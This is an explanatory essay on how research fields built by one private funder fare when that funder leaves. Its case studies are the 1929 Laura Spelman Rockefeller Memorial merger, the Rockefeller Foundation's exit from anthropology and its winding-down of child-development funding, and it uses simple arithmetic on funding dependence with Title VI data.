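# What happens to patron-built fields when their main funder withdraws

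## What is a patron-built field, and in what ways can its patron leave?

A patron-built field is a research field in which one private funder paid for most of the early posts, training and meetings. Several well-known fields in the United States developed more or less this way. In the 1920s the Laura Spelman Rockefeller Memorial, a private foundation, put large sums into the social sciences. After the Second World War the Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation ran the conferences at which mathematicians, engineers and physiologists worked out cybernetics, the study of feedback and control in machines and living things. The Ford Foundation did much to expand area studies, the study of a world region through its languages, history, politics and economy together. A recent example is AI safety, research on how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, which gets most of its philanthropic money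 through one grantmaker, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025).

A field's main funder is the one whose support no other existing funder could immediately replace. A withdrawal is any large and lasting fall in that support. Its effect on the field depends a good deal on what the money was paying for.

### How one funder builds a field

A funder who wants a new field pays for doctoral fellowships to train people in the subject, and for professorships and research centers where they can work afterwards. Without those later posts, fellowships mostly train people for other fields. Journals and meetings let researchers read and argue with one another. Muehlhauser (2017), in *New Report on Early Field Growth*, surveyed eight cases, from bioethics to cryonics, for the grantmaker that is now Coefficient Giving. He concluded that funders had already tried most of the "obvious"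 methods, and that those methods often work.

Biomedical engineering is about as pure an example of a patron-built field as one can find. A spokesman for the Whitaker Foundation said that for years no other institution in the country gave the field any organized support (Bloom 2005, *A catalyst of the bioengineering field plans its farewell*). The foundation's spending rose to $70 million a year, which supported nearly 2,000 students and faculty and helped several universities build laboratories. One grantee, Peter Ma, said the Whitaker grant supported him until he was ready to compete for money from the National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of American medical research. The Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of donors, counts 22 biomedical engineering departments in the early 1990s and 80 later.

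Area studies had several patrons in turn. The Rockefeller Archive Center traces the effort to a conference that the Rockefeller Foundation held in 1944 for university scholars, Carnegie Corporation officers and men who had worked in wartime military training. Columbia University's Russian Institute followed in 1946, then programs on Eastern Europe, Asia, Africa and Latin America. The foundation spent over $8 million on them between 1946 and 1954. Carnegie shared the early work, and Ford expanded it in the 1960s. Rockefeller and Carnegie chose to rework the strongest existing university centers, and most of the resulting programs still exist. Housing the programs in universities probably matters as much as the amount spent, since a university can keep paying professors long after a foundation stops funding them.

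### The ways of leaving

A field can lose its patron in a merger even if the money doesn't shrink. When the Laura Spelman Rockefeller Memorial merged into the much larger Rockefeller Foundation in 1929, the family's wealth was still there. But a merger can remove the officers who knew the field and the budget reserved for it, and the field must then compete with everything else the larger foundation does.

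A change of program looks similar to the grantee, but the funder continues to operate and spends its money on something else. The Hewlett Foundation made its last grants in conflict resolution in 2004, after what it called twenty years of field-building. Ford's exit from area studies and the MacArthur Foundation's exit from nuclear security were also changes of program. Because the funder is still solvent and usually on good terms with its grantees, it can soften the exit with a tapering grant, a final grant that shrinks over a stated period so that the recipient can find other money.

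Sometimes a patron withdraws just by ending the meetings it hosts, as the Macy Foundation did with its cybernetics conferences in 1953. Meetings are cheap, and nobody loses a salary when they end. But if a field's members hold posts in a dozen different disciplines, the meetings may be the only thing that brings them together as a group.

An insolvent patron cannot taper its funding. The FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, collapsed with its parent in 2022, and grantees risked losing money they had already received as well as money they expected. A bankrupt estate can legally demand the return of money it paid out before failing, which is called a clawback.

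A patron may also leave because the public purpose that justified the money is gone. Russian studies in America, for example, owed much of its support to the Cold War and lost that justification when the war ended. Other funders often gave for the same reason, so they may leave just when the field needs them to replace the patron. Governments can also declare that a purpose no longer applies. Title VI, a federal program begun in 1958, funds university centers and fellowships for foreign languages and area studies. Magdó (2026) recounts in *Title VI Today and the Future(s) of SEEES* that the Department of Education cancelled the grants of all 228 recipients in September 2025 as "inconsistent with the Administration's priorities". Congress restored the program's funding in January 2026.

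These types overlap in practice, since a foundation may change its program because the old purpose has gone. The notice that grantees receive varies even more than the patron's motive for leaving. Whitaker's governing committee decided in 1991 to increase spending, use up all the foundation's money and close in 2006, which gave biomedical engineers fifteen years to find other support. FTX's grantees had no comparable period in which to look for new funding.

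### What counts as survival

It is easy to call a field dead or thriving without saying what one has counted. Five things are countable, at least in principle:

- salaried posts in the field
- new doctorates each year
- journals that still publish
- annual money from all sources
- use of the name, for instance by departments, societies and job advertisements

These measures do not all change at the same time. Students who have already enrolled may finish their doctorates years after the fellowships stop. Posts can outlast the research they were meant for, because a tenured professor who loses a grant can keep the job and study something else. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (2026) gives some evidence of this from a different setting. Scientists affected by tensions between the United States and China lost federal funding relative to a comparison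 group, and they also moved away from their usual topics more often, which a count of professors would not show.

Measuring a field by its publications also requires choosing between its number of papers and its share of all papers. *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields* (Singh, Barme and colleagues, 2022) uses the yearly share because the total number of papers in the repository it studied doubled every six years. At that rate, a field whose share halves in six years is still publishing as many papers as before. It has declined relative to other fields, but it may not have lost any researchers.

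The name is the strangest of the five measures because a field can lose it while its ideas spread. Cybernetics is the standard example, and the Dubberly Design Office describes it today as "at once everywhere and nowhere". The engineer Karl D. Stephan notes in his review of Ronald Kline's history *The Cybernetics Moment* that grant proposals mentioning cybernetics were in great favor in the 1950s. After that decade, engineers and computer scientists kept developing feedback control and information theory but largely stopped using the word.

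An engineer who takes an idea from an interdisciplinary field publishes it in an engineering journal and teaches it to engineering students, who learn it as engineering. People keep the field's shared label while it attracts grants and readers, then drop it and keep the idea. The sociologist Robert K. Merton called the general process "obliteration by incorporation", in which an idea becomes so familiar that nobody cites its source any more. The idea succeeds, but people whose training and job titles carry the old name may not, because fewer departments will advertise jobs under that name.

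### The arithmetic of dependence

Suppose the main funder pays a share *s* of a field's costs, and everyone else pays the remaining 1 − *s*. The main funder leaves, and others replace a fraction *r* of what it used to pay, which adds *rs*. The field then keeps

(1 − *s*) + *rs* = 1 − *s*(1 − *r*)

of its former money. With *r* at 0.25, so that others replace a quarter of the loss, the results for a lightly and a heavily dependent field are:

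| | *s* = 0.2 | *s* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Others paid before | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Others add after the withdrawal | 0.05 | 0.175 |
| Field keeps | 0.85 | 0.475 |
| Rise needed in others' spending | 6% | 58% |

The lightly dependent field has a bad year or two, while the heavily dependent field loses more than half its money. The last row shows that holding *r* constant makes the heavily dependent field look better off than it would be. To replace the same quarter of the patron's money, its remaining funders must raise their spending by more than half, while the lightly dependent field's funders must raise theirs by only about 6%. In reality, *r* is likely to be lower where *s* is high.

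When a patron cuts only part of its grant, the share of the budget lost is *s* times the fraction of the grant cut. Harvard's Davis Center for Russian and Eurasian Studies drew about 17 to 18% of its budget from Title VI when the program's grants fell by 46%, according to The Harvard Crimson. A cut of that size removes roughly 8% of the center's budget before any replacement funding.

One complication with *r* is that replacement money may have different effects. Babina, He and colleagues found in *The Color of Money* that when the federal share of American researchers' funding fell, the private share rose, and that the two had opposite effects. Federal money made researchers more likely to stay in academia, while private money made them more likely to patent and to join established firms. A field could therefore recover its funding and still lose academic researchers.

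The fraction *r* can also be negative, because other funders may cut their own spending when the patron leaves. Universities competing for Title VI grants must show that they already have the courses and library holdings, so they spend their own money to qualify. In Magdó's account, the 2025 cancellation immediately removed that incentive, and some universities froze or ended language posts. The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill announced that it would close its six area studies centers, then said after protests that it was revising the decision. If other funders cut spending by a quarter of what the patron used to pay, *r* is −0.25, and a field with *s* at 0.2 keeps 0.75 of its money instead of 0.85.

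### Total cost and flexible money

The formula gives a misleading answer if *s* is a share of the wrong total. Most of a mature field's spending goes to salaries and buildings, which universities have already committed to. Much less money is available to start new work, and a patron can supply most of this flexible money while paying for very little of the field's total spending.

A hypothetical field costs 100 a year. Universities pay 90 for salaries and buildings. The other 10 is flexible money, and the main funder gives 8 of it, which is only 8% of the field's total cost. If that funder leaves and others replace a quarter of its contribution with flexible money, the field keeps 94% of its budget, but its flexible money falls from 10 to 4.

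Real figures for Title VI have much the same shape. The program is public, so it is not a patron in the strict sense, but it has left unusually good records. The National Academies' *Supporting Research, Education, and Training* found that Title VI supplied just 3% of the resources that its university centers reported for 2002–2004, while the universities themselves supplied 93%. By activity the picture changes:

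| Activity | Title VI share of funds |
|---|---|
| Area studies instruction | 0.8% |
| Commonly taught languages | 2.4% |
| Less commonly taught languages | 9.4% |
| Outreach to schools and the public | 21.6% |

The choice of total affects *s* even more than the choice of activity does. When the committee asked nine universities about the centers' own budgets, excluding the regular departments around them, federal money often made up 30 to 65% of those budgets. So *s* can correctly be 0.03 or 0.5 for the same grants, depending on the total used.

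Georgetown University is the clearest example of what flexible money does. Title VI funds let Georgetown teach Turkish when only two or three students wanted it. Enrollment grew, the university took over the whole cost, and the grant money then went to a Persian instructor, in the hope that the same thing would happen again. If the grant had ended at that point, Georgetown would have kept Turkish but lost Persian and whatever language came after it. A count of the next year's courses would have shown very little of that loss.

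According to Magdó, the 2025 cancellation eliminated over $30 million in fellowships for around 1,900 students. It also put at risk the staff who run outreach and administer the fellowships, whose salaries typically come from the grants. A small center can be even more exposed. Irizarry (2025), in *Federal funding cut threatens CU Boulder's Center for Asian Studies*, reported that the loss of two grants worth about $500,000 could leave the center without most of its dedicated faculty.

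### The problem of inference

Fields can shrink without losing a patron, so a patron's departure doesn't necessarily explain the decline that follows it. Singh and colleagues fitted a single rise-and-fall curve to 72 research fields, and 66 of them matched it well. They included only fields with one clear peak at least three years from either end of the data. This excluded fields that had not declined, so the result can't be used to estimate how common decline is. It does suggest that a long slide after a peak is ordinary for a field, with or without a departing patron. The decline of cybernetics also has an explanation other than the loss of a patron. In Issues in Science and Technology's *A Coming of (Information) Age Story*, David Auerbach takes from Kline's history the view that cybernetics faded because its leading figures died and younger researchers cared less for it.

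A foundation may also leave because it already thinks a field has little promise, in which case the field would have declined even if the funding had continued. The opposite bias exists too. Whitaker planned its closing for a date by which it expected biomedical engineering to need no special support, so the field's continued growth is weak evidence of what would happen to a field whose patron left at a bad moment.

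Economists studying present-day grants can partly separate the effect of funding from the ability of the researchers who receive it. Perlman, in slides for *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, calls a researcher's funding "endogenous" because good researchers attract more money and would also have produced more without it. The full study, by Babina, He and colleagues, therefore looked at large, temporary federal cuts that hit one narrow field for reasons peculiar to it, and followed researchers at 22 universities who were already working there. Publications and the founding of high-tech companies fell, while patenting rose. This is decent evidence that losing money reduces research, but the cuts were temporary and the researchers could turn to other federal programs, so the loss was milder than losing a main funder for good.

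Historical cases are less clean, since each has one patron, one field and one date. A historian can still ask whether the decline began before the withdrawal, and how the fields a patron dropped compare with those it kept. But the withdrawal could still have caused a decline that began before the patron's official exit. *Science under Threat?* (2026) examined papers by economists at 53 American universities that announced hiring freezes, layoffs or smaller doctoral intakes because of federal cuts. The papers changed in the three months before each university's announcement, seemingly because people heard the bad news early or responded to the same pressures that later forced the announcement.

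## What happened to the social sciences when the Laura Spelman Rockefeller Memorial closed in 1929?

The social sciences kept most of their money when the Memorial closed and merged into the Rockefeller Foundation. The Foundation took over most of the Memorial's endowment, kept funding the same universities, and supported more research fellows in 1933 than in 1929. The main loss was breadth, and it came gradually. The Memorial had funded social science in general, but by 1934 the Foundation had settled on three subjects. The Depression also began in the year of the merger and caused some of the changes that seem to result from it.

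### The Memorial under Beardsley Ruml

John D. Rockefeller set up the Memorial in October 1918 in honor of his late wife, to help women and children. At first it worked mostly through religious organizations. Seim's *The Laura Spelman Rockefeller Memorial* (2014), a chapter in a history of Rockefeller support for social science, gives the Memorial's original endowment as over $13 million. Rockefeller added roughly $60 million in January 1921, which paid for its turn to social science.

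Beardsley Ruml, a psychologist, became the Memorial's director in 1922 at the age of 27. In a memorandum that September, he argued that social welfare work needed well-tested general knowledge of how people behave, and that developing the social sciences would provide it. Lawrence Frank, who later joined the staff, surveyed American graduate training in 1923. He found little teaching of research methods and very few dissertations based on empirical work, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center, and he complained that there were no research fellowships. The Memorial then paid for fellowships in every social science.

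It appropriated about $40 million in all, over half of it for social science research. Ruml preferred to back institutions that were already solid, so a few places received a large part of the money. Between 1923 and 1929 the Memorial supported the creation of five university research centers, whose specialties Seim describes in another chapter, *Research Centres* (2014):

- The University of Chicago studied city life across several disciplines. It received $3.4 million from the Memorial in total, including $1.1 million for a social science building.
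- Columbia University ($1.4 million) worked on the overlap between law, politics and the other social sciences.
- The London School of Economics ($1.25 million) concentrated on economic research.
- Harvard University ($1.2 million) took up industrial psychology, and also experimented with replacing social ethics by empirical analysis.
- The University of North Carolina studied race relations.

The grants transformed the London School of Economics, which used them to put up buildings, improve its library, hire full-time faculty and enlarge a tiny endowment. Outside the universities, the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, received $2.8 million.

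Another $2.7 million went to the Social Science Research Council. The political scientist Charles Merriam wanted a body that would bring the disciplines together, and Ruml helped him and others establish it in 1923. Seven scholarly societies, from economics to anthropology, appointed its members. Its committees of scholars planned research and awarded fellowships, largely with the Memorial's money. The Council's own staff did no research. The Council describes the Memorial as the leading funder of American social science throughout the 1920s.

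### Why the trustees merged it

In 1927 Raymond Fosdick, a trustee of the Rockefeller Foundation, began to reorganize all the Rockefeller philanthropies. Several boards were funding research separately, and there was a growing sense that they needed coordination. Fosdick wanted to put all the research, whether medical, natural or social, inside the Foundation. Some trustees had a more personal reason to agree. They complained about Ruml's autonomy and how freely he spent.

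In May 1928 the reorganization committee recommended that the Memorial stop existing as a separate body, and the merger took effect on January 3, 1929. Nobody involved appears to have thought that social science had failed or no longer deserved support, so a patron's loss of faith does not complicate this case.

The Memorial's officers had time to prepare for its closure and used it to review their work. In November 1927, as Seim recounts in *Preparing for the Merger with the Rockefeller Foundation*, the trustees formally adopted eleven principles that Ruml had been working on for five years. Several concerned independence. The Memorial was to have no direct influence on research findings and was to find workable ways of supporting studies of controversial subjects. Others committed it to supporting individual fellowships, many types of institution, both pure and applied work, and studies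 of broad subject matter. The principles' general aim was a "better understanding of modern society", and none of them specified a topic to favor for funding.

The Rockefeller Archive Center credits principles that Ruml and his staff wrote between 1922 and 1924 with shaping the Rockefeller Foundation's social science work for decades. That seems right for the fellowships and the emphasis on empirical research, but the commitment to breadth lasted about five years after the merger.

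### Where the Memorial's money went

The new Division of Social Sciences, directed by Edmund E. Day, took over the Memorial's program in the field. Sydnor Walker, an economist on the Memorial's staff, joined the division and became its assistant director, so some knowledge of the grantees survived the merger.

More than $17 million of the Memorial's remaining funds went to projects in memory of Laura Spelman Rockefeller. Another $10 million created the Spelman Fund of New York, a separate board. According to Empire ADC's archive guide, *Laura Spelman Rockefeller Memorial records, 1916-1949*, the fund was to administer some of the Memorial's grants in child study, parent education and interracial relations. It went on to work mainly in public administration for about twenty years.

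The accounts in the Rockefeller Foundation's *Annual Report 1929* show that, besides these two sums, $53.0 million of Memorial principal passed to the Foundation, whose own principal was $150.3 million. The Memorial therefore supplied about 26% of the combined endowment, but no rule reserved that share for social science.

The merger agreement protected promises the Memorial had already made. In 1929 the Rockefeller Foundation paid $4.6 million on commitments outside its normal program, to recipients as varied as Spelman College and the Boy Scouts.

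### From social science in general to three fields

In its first year the Division funded almost any kind of work in the social sciences, including a survey of crime in Boston, an international history of prices, research on compensation for car accidents and a school of city planning. Max Mason, who became the Foundation's president in 1930, later described the policy of 1929 as advancing knowledge "without particular limitation".

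Sources differ on when wide-ranging Rockefeller support for the social sciences gave way to support for selected fields. A Rockefeller Foundation timeline places the choice of three fields (international relations, economic stabilization and public administration) a year after the merger, which would be 1930. The Rockefeller Archive Center's *Creation and History of Social Science Research Council* dates the change to 1933–34.

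The Rockefeller Foundation's annual reports mostly establish when it chose its three fields in the social sciences. The *Annual Report 1933* describes two programs running side by side, as they had in the years just before. One supported social science as a whole, and the other concentrated on three areas. The third area was then "community organization and planning", and the Foundation still counted public administration among its lesser interests, although it was starting to see opportunities there. In the *Annual Report 1934*, Mason announced the decision, reached that year, that the Division would work on international relations, economic security and public administration. The *Annual Report 1935* lists the same three fields, with "social security" as the name of the economic one.

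The idea of concentrating on three areas goes back to the early 1930s, and 1930 may well be right for its first version. The narrowing to the three fields historians usually name dates from 1934. The timeline probably gives the 1934 list with the earlier decision.

The grants of 1933 show the policy about halfway through the change:

| Social science appropriations, 1933 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Economic planning and control | $432,500 |
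| International relations | $224,000 |
| Community organization and planning | $157,500 |
| General program (centers, fellowships, small grants) | $702,000 |
| Everything else | $120,000 |
| Total | $1,636,000 |

Half of the money already went to the three areas of concentration, which helped economists who studied business cycles. The National Bureau of Economic Research, a private institute that measured national income and economic fluctuations, had relied on the Memorial in the 1920s. It received more than $5 million over the next two decades, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center's *Understanding the Business Cycle*. Public administration gained too. The Rockefeller Archive Center records that in 1935 the Foundation began a formal program in the field with a $1 million grant to the Spelman Fund, which the Memorial's last grant had created. Anthropology and other subjects did much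 worse.

### The merger and the Depression

Annual grants before and after 1929 can be compared only roughly. The Memorial gave over $20 million to social science research, nearly all of it in the seven years after Ruml arrived, which averages around $3 million a year. In 1933 the Foundation appropriated $1.6 million. It granted another $589,000 from a special emergency fund, mostly for studies of the government's recovery programs and related economic questions. The total of $2.2 million is about a quarter below the Memorial's average.

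The Foundation's average over a longer period is less certain. Jones-Kern (2008), writing on the history of anthropology, puts the combined social science giving of the Memorial and the Foundation at nearly $55 million between 1918 and 1940. Subtracting $20 million for the Memorial leaves up to $35 million for the Foundation from 1929 to 1940, or about $2.9 million a year, which would be hardly any fall. But if the $55 million includes the whole $40 million that the Memorial appropriated for all purposes, the Foundation's average drops to about $1.25 million a year. I put more weight on the 1933 figures because the Foundation itemized them.

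The Foundation's income fell much further than a quarter:

| | 1929 | 1933 | 1934 | 1935 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | $14.1m | $8.3m | $8.2m | $7.9m |
| Total payments | $19.0m | $14.8m | $12.7m | $12.7m |
| Held for grants already promised, at year's end | $67.4m | $40.2m | $33.7m | $30.4m |

Payments fell more slowly than income because the Foundation was spending money it had already set aside for promised grants. Many of its grants ran for five years or more. In 1929, for example, it voted $850,000 over ten years to an institute of international studies in Geneva, and the payments continued through the worst of the Depression. Prices also dropped sharply in these years, so each dollar bought more research than it had in 1929.

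Without the merger, the Memorial could probably have spent about as much on social science as the Foundation did, which was $1.6 million, or $2.2 million with the emergency grants. If the Memorial's $53.0 million had earned the same return in 1933 as the Foundation's funds, its income would have been about $2.2 million. If it had also kept the $27 million that went to memorial projects and the Spelman Fund, its income would have been about $3.2 million. It would have spent part of this on other causes, as it always had.

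On this estimate, the Depression accounts for most or all of the fall in funding. Its weak point is that a separate Memorial could have spent its capital as well as its income, and the trustees' complaints about Ruml suggest he might have tried.

The narrowing of subjects is harder to blame on the Depression alone. Mason explained the decisions of 1934 partly by "diminished resources" at a time of greater need, but the Foundation narrowed its other programs in the same period, choosing mental health within medicine and modern biology within the natural sciences. This policy covered the whole Foundation, and it applied to the social sciences because the merger had made them part of the Foundation. A separate Memorial would have had less to spend, but its trustees had recently adopted principles that favored broad subject matter, so they might have made smaller grants across the same range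 of subjects.

### The five centers and the Council

All five university centers were still receiving general support for social science in 1933–34. Columbia, Harvard and Chicago could each draw $50,000 outright and up to $25,000 more conditionally. North Carolina had $30,000, and the London School of Economics had $20,000 outright and $10,000 conditionally. Chicago also had $500,000 available for endowment, which would give it a permanent income. The Memorial had paid for Chicago's social science building, which opened in November 1929, ten months after the Memorial closed.

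The Foundation added other centers to the list, and by 1933 it was supporting nineteen institutions in this way, as far apart as Stockholm, Beirut and Tientsin. The few centers that had been favored earlier now had more competitors for a smaller income.

Harvard's grants show how the support then shrank. Its committee on social science research had received $50,000 a year since 1932, plus up to $25,000 to match what it raised elsewhere. The Harvard Crimson reported in *Grant for Social Science Research Reduced This Year* (1935) that a new five-year grant would provide $200,000 outright and up to $100,000 in matching money. This came to $40,000 and up to $20,000 a year, a cut of one fifth. The committee had raised nearly $20,000 from outside in the previous year. It awarded $52,081 to 43 scholars in 1935. In 1936, it granted $37,381 for 31 investigations, according to The Harvard Crimson's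 *Committee on Research in the Social Sciences*.

For Chicago, Columbia and Harvard, the Foundation's summary accounts combine social science with medicine and natural science, which makes their totals useless here. Four other recipients are easier to follow:

| Foundation payments | 1929 | 1934 | 1935 |
|---|---|---|---|
| London School of Economics, without buildings | $35,600 | $65,800 | $21,600 |
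| University of North Carolina, research programs | $45,000 | $35,000 | $30,000 |
| National Bureau of Economic Research | $37,500 | $83,900 | $73,900 |
| Social Science Research Council | $395,800 | at least $357,000 | at least $319,500 |

Payments to the National Bureau, which worked on one of the chosen subjects, roughly doubled, while those to North Carolina fell by a third. Payments to London rose and then fell steeply, though the amount paid in a single year depends on when a grantee draws its money. The overall pattern fits a funder moving from supporting institutions to supporting topics.

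The Council fared better than most of the centers. It administered 46 American fellowships in 1929 and 45 in 1933, while the Foundation's own fellowships for foreign social scientists rose from 130 to 163. But it lost *Social Science Abstracts*, a monthly digest with 1,400 contributors that had printed more than 11,000 summaries in its first twelve issues. The digest closed in 1933 because it cost too much, even though the Foundation was still helping to pay for it.

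The Council stayed useful to the Foundation partly by following its priorities. When the Foundation turned to selected fields in 1933–34, the Council promoted them through committees on subjects such as international relations and public administration. It also took on emergency work, including $50,000 of statistical studies for the federal relief agency and a $100,000 project to improve government statistics. Foundation staff wrote in 1933 that if the Council did not exist, someone would probably have to create it.

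In 1951 the Rockefeller Foundation gave the Social Science Research Council $1.5 million in capital, which brought the total from the Memorial and the Foundation to $10 million. The Council was still working with the Foundation after the Foundation's Division of Social Sciences no longer existed.

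## Which fields lost their support after the Rockefeller merger?

The Rockefeller Foundation excluded anthropology from new grants in 1933–34 and had stopped funding it entirely by 1940. Child study and parent education, which the Laura Spelman Rockefeller Memorial had built up together, kept some Rockefeller funding for about a decade after the merger, largely because other Rockefeller boards took an interest. University research on children continued after that funding ended, but the national movement to teach mothers the findings did not survive, at least in the form the Memorial had paid for.

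### Anthropology's 4%

Anthropology was always a small part of Rockefeller social science. Jones-Kern, working from the Foundation's archives, puts its share at $2.2 million, or 4% of all Rockefeller social science money from 1918 to 1940. The figure is approximate because the archival list Jones-Kern cites for it covers only 1929 to 1937, and the total includes several hundred thousand dollars for projects that were barely anthropology, such as race biology at the University of Hawaii.

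But 4% of a very large patron's spending could make up much of the flexible money in a small discipline. Columbia's department was already well established, while Chicago's was still trying to become a leading center for graduate training, and more than $100,000 of Rockefeller money helped it do so. Harvard received a similar sum in the early 1930s and used it to support large numbers of graduate students, which no other American anthropology department could do at the time.

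Australia depended most on the grants. They allowed the University of Sydney to found its anthropology department and hire the British anthropologist A. R. Radcliffe-Brown to lead it. They also paid for *Oceania*, the main journal for fieldwork in the South Pacific, and for research by more than twenty people, including Reo Fortune on the island of Dobu and Raymond Firth on Tikopia. Within ten years the grantees had published over 170 works. Jones-Kern concludes that cultural anthropology in the region could not have developed as it did without Rockefeller money.

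### Why the Foundation dropped it

The officers had begun to favor subjects that bore directly on current problems. In the Rockefeller Foundation's report for 1933, its president, Max Mason, wrote that the foundation was concentrating on fields that contributed to the study of human behavior, "with the aim of control through understanding". Anthropology might have fit that description, but Mason's foreword to the next year's report emphasized research that met "definite and clearly recognized needs". A study of life on a Pacific island was hard to defend on those terms during the Depression.

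Jones-Kern attributes the new policy to the Depression and the wish to concentrate on urgent issues. Jones-Kern's own tentative suggestion is that anthropology had always done badly because it had few practical uses.

Lack of money can't fully explain the exclusion, because the Foundation's social science funding recovered. A yearbook entry from the time, reposted as *1938 Rockefeller Foundation* (2013), gives its social science appropriations for 1938 as $3,762,500, well above their 1933 level. Its special interests were still the three fields it had chosen in 1934, and it chose not to fund new anthropology even though it could have afforded some by then.

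Some existing grantees received tapering grants, and the first cuts were mild. The Foundation's accounts list four recipients of the kind Jones-Kern describes:

| Foundation payments | 1933 | 1934 |
|---|---|---|
| International Institute of African Languages and Cultures, London | $28,894 | $31,228 |
| University of Hawaii, research programs | $23,333 | $16,667 |
| Australian National Research Council | $16,577 | $13,540 |
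| Laboratory of Anthropology, Santa Fe | $9,460 | $8,750 |

Together they received about 10% less in 1934. The London institute's increase may only reflect the dollar's fall against the pound. The Bishop Museum in Honolulu, which had received $6,500 in 1933, was no longer among the named recipients of research money. The Australian grants seem to have lasted until about 1938, the date of a final report on twelve years of funding in the Foundation's files. That gave the Australians roughly five years to find other support.

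### What anthropology kept

The departments lasted. Sydney trained a generation of specialists on the South Pacific and remained a base for fieldwork for decades. Harvard's graduates headed most of the new graduate departments of physical anthropology after the Second World War, and they took Harvard's curriculum with them. Jones-Kern also found that work from the Pacific research program had been cited 457 times since 1990. The citations are good evidence that the old fieldwork kept its value, but not that researchers did much new fieldwork once the grants stopped.

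Museum anthropology did worse, and it was in trouble before the last grants ended. *Museums and Anthropology in the Nineteenth Century*, citing the historian George Stocking, describes it as stranded in a backwater by the time the Second World War broke out. Anthropologists had been turning from studying collections of objects to studying behavior, and foundation money for behavioral research reinforced the change, weakening museum anthropology.

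Anthropology also found a new patron quickly, the Wenner-Gren Foundation, which dates from 1941, about a year after the last Rockefeller payments. *Patrons of the Human Experience*, a history of the foundation, traces how a "tiny, almost clubby discipline" became a major academic enterprise after the war. Anthropology is therefore a poor test of what happens when nobody replaces the patron. Its low cost may have made it easier to rescue than most fields.

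### The Memorial's program for children

In 1923 the Memorial's trustees wanted ideas for spending about a million dollars a year on children. Lawrence Frank, who would run the program, proposed scientific research on child development, with small study groups in which mothers would learn the results. In an essay in Benjamin's *Private Philanthropy and Public Elementary and Secondary Education* (1980), the historian Steven Schlossman argues that child development would not have become a respectable academic field without this money.

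Universities needed some persuading. Harvard turned the offer down. Berkeley's leaders showed little enthusiasm until Frank opened negotiations with Stanford. At Minnesota, critics attacked the intellectual value of research on children, and the established departments wanted the money for themselves. The Memorial eventually gave $100,000 a year to each of the institutes at Teachers College (Columbia University's school of education), Iowa, Berkeley, Toronto and Minnesota. Elicker and Barbour, in *University Laboratory Preschools in the 21st Century*, count at least nine institutes that Frank influenced, including one at Yale.

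A committee of the National Research Council, a body that organizes American scientists, connected the researchers. It awarded fellowships and held conferences, and its 1927 directory listed 425 scientists, according to the National Library of Medicine.

Frank relied on associations to reach mothers. The Federation for Child Study, a small group of New York women, received $40,000 a year from 1924. It hired the first full-time staff in its 36 years and renamed itself the Child Study Association of America. The American Association of University Women took money to run study groups for graduates. A National Council of Parent Education followed in 1925. The Memorial also paid for one- and two-year fellowships to train women as professional parent educators, and for a time there were too few to meet the demand.

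### A slow exit through other boards

Rockefeller support for research on children ended in stages. The Spelman Fund, which the Memorial had endowed as it closed, took over some of the grants. The Society for Research in Child Development's *Developments* (2014) recounts that John D. Rockefeller Jr. also created a separate Davison Fund, which worked on child welfare from 1930 to 1942. The General Education Board, an older Rockefeller board for schools and colleges, had its own program in child growth and development. Yearbook entries reposted as *1938 General Education Board* (2013) and *1939 General Education Board* (2013) both describe that program as "now coming to a close".

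Frank moved with the work, joining the General Education Board in 1933 and becoming vice-president of the Macy Foundation in 1936. The field probably benefited from having the same officer argue for it at one board after another. Jones-Kern's account of anthropology includes nobody in a similar role.

The General Education Board was meanwhile becoming more interested in teenagers, many of whom could not find work in the Depression. Robert Havighurst, in another essay in Benjamin, reports that the Board spent almost $9 million between 1933 and 1941 on experiments in teenagers' education. Some of this paid for a large study of adolescents, so psychologists willing to work on an older age group could still find Rockefeller money.

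Raymond Fosdick, the trustee who had planned the merger, later wrote *The Story of the Rockefeller Foundation*. Schlossman found no mention of the earlier child development program or of Frank in its relevant sections.

### Did university posts make the difference?

An association that depends on grants may have to dismiss its staff when the grants end, while a university does not have to. If that difference explains who survived, the institutes should have survived and the associations closed. Rockefeller officers sometimes acted on a similar idea. When the General Education Board wanted to stop running surveys of school systems in 1928, it gave George Peabody College in Nashville $800,000 to take them over, and the director of the surveys joined the college's faculty.

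The record supports the explanation only in part:

| Work | Where it was based | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Iowa institute | University | Closed in 1974 |
| Minnesota institute | University | Still open in 1968 |
| Sydney anthropology | University | Trained researchers for decades |
| Lincoln School | University | Closed despite an endowment |
| National Research Council committee | Grant-funded committee | Disbanded in 1933 |
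| National Council of Parent Education | Association | Still publishing in 1938 |
| Society for Research in Child Development | Association | About 5,300 members |
| Parent-teacher associations | Association | About 12 million members in 1966 |

Iowa is the best-documented institute. It opened in 1917, before the Memorial existed. In 1933, the university's president spoke at a celebration on how it had become "an integral part of the University", according to the program in the State University of Iowa's *Pioneering in Child Welfare* (1933). The psychologist Robert Sears directed it for much of the 1940s, and Kurt Lewin, a founder of social psychology, worked there (Unlocking the Airwaves, *Iowa Child Welfare Research Station*). The University of Iowa's *Iowa Child Welfare Research Station* dates its closing to 1974, about 35 years after the General Education Board ended its program. But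 Iowa had support of its own before Frank arrived, so it is weaker evidence than an institute that began with Rockefeller money.

Minnesota's institute did begin that way, and one of its secretaries worked there from 1926 to 1968. The institute at Teachers College was the first Frank set up, and he expected it to lead the others, but Schlossman describes its administration as tumultuous and says it never quite achieved what it had promised.

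The National Council of Parent Education fits the explanation, though the evidence is thin. The Online Books Page's *More about National Council of Parent Education* lists a guide to summer courses that the council issued in 1938, when the General Education Board was already closing its child development program. The timing suggests that the council and the program ended together, but doesn't prove that the end of one caused the end of the other.

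When the National Research Council's committee disbanded in 1933, the new Society for Research in Child Development took over its mandate. The founding proposal, reproduced in Society for Research in Child Development (2009), provided for regional meetings and a national conference every two years, which cost far less than an institute. The society's early presidents included George Stoddard of Iowa and John Anderson of Minnesota, whose universities already paid their salaries. The society could survive as an association partly because its members had university posts.

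The society also kept some of Frank's practical purpose. Hagen says in *SRCD and Social Policy* that it has aimed since 1933 both to encourage research and to get people to use the findings to benefit children. But it did not take on a national network of study groups for mothers.

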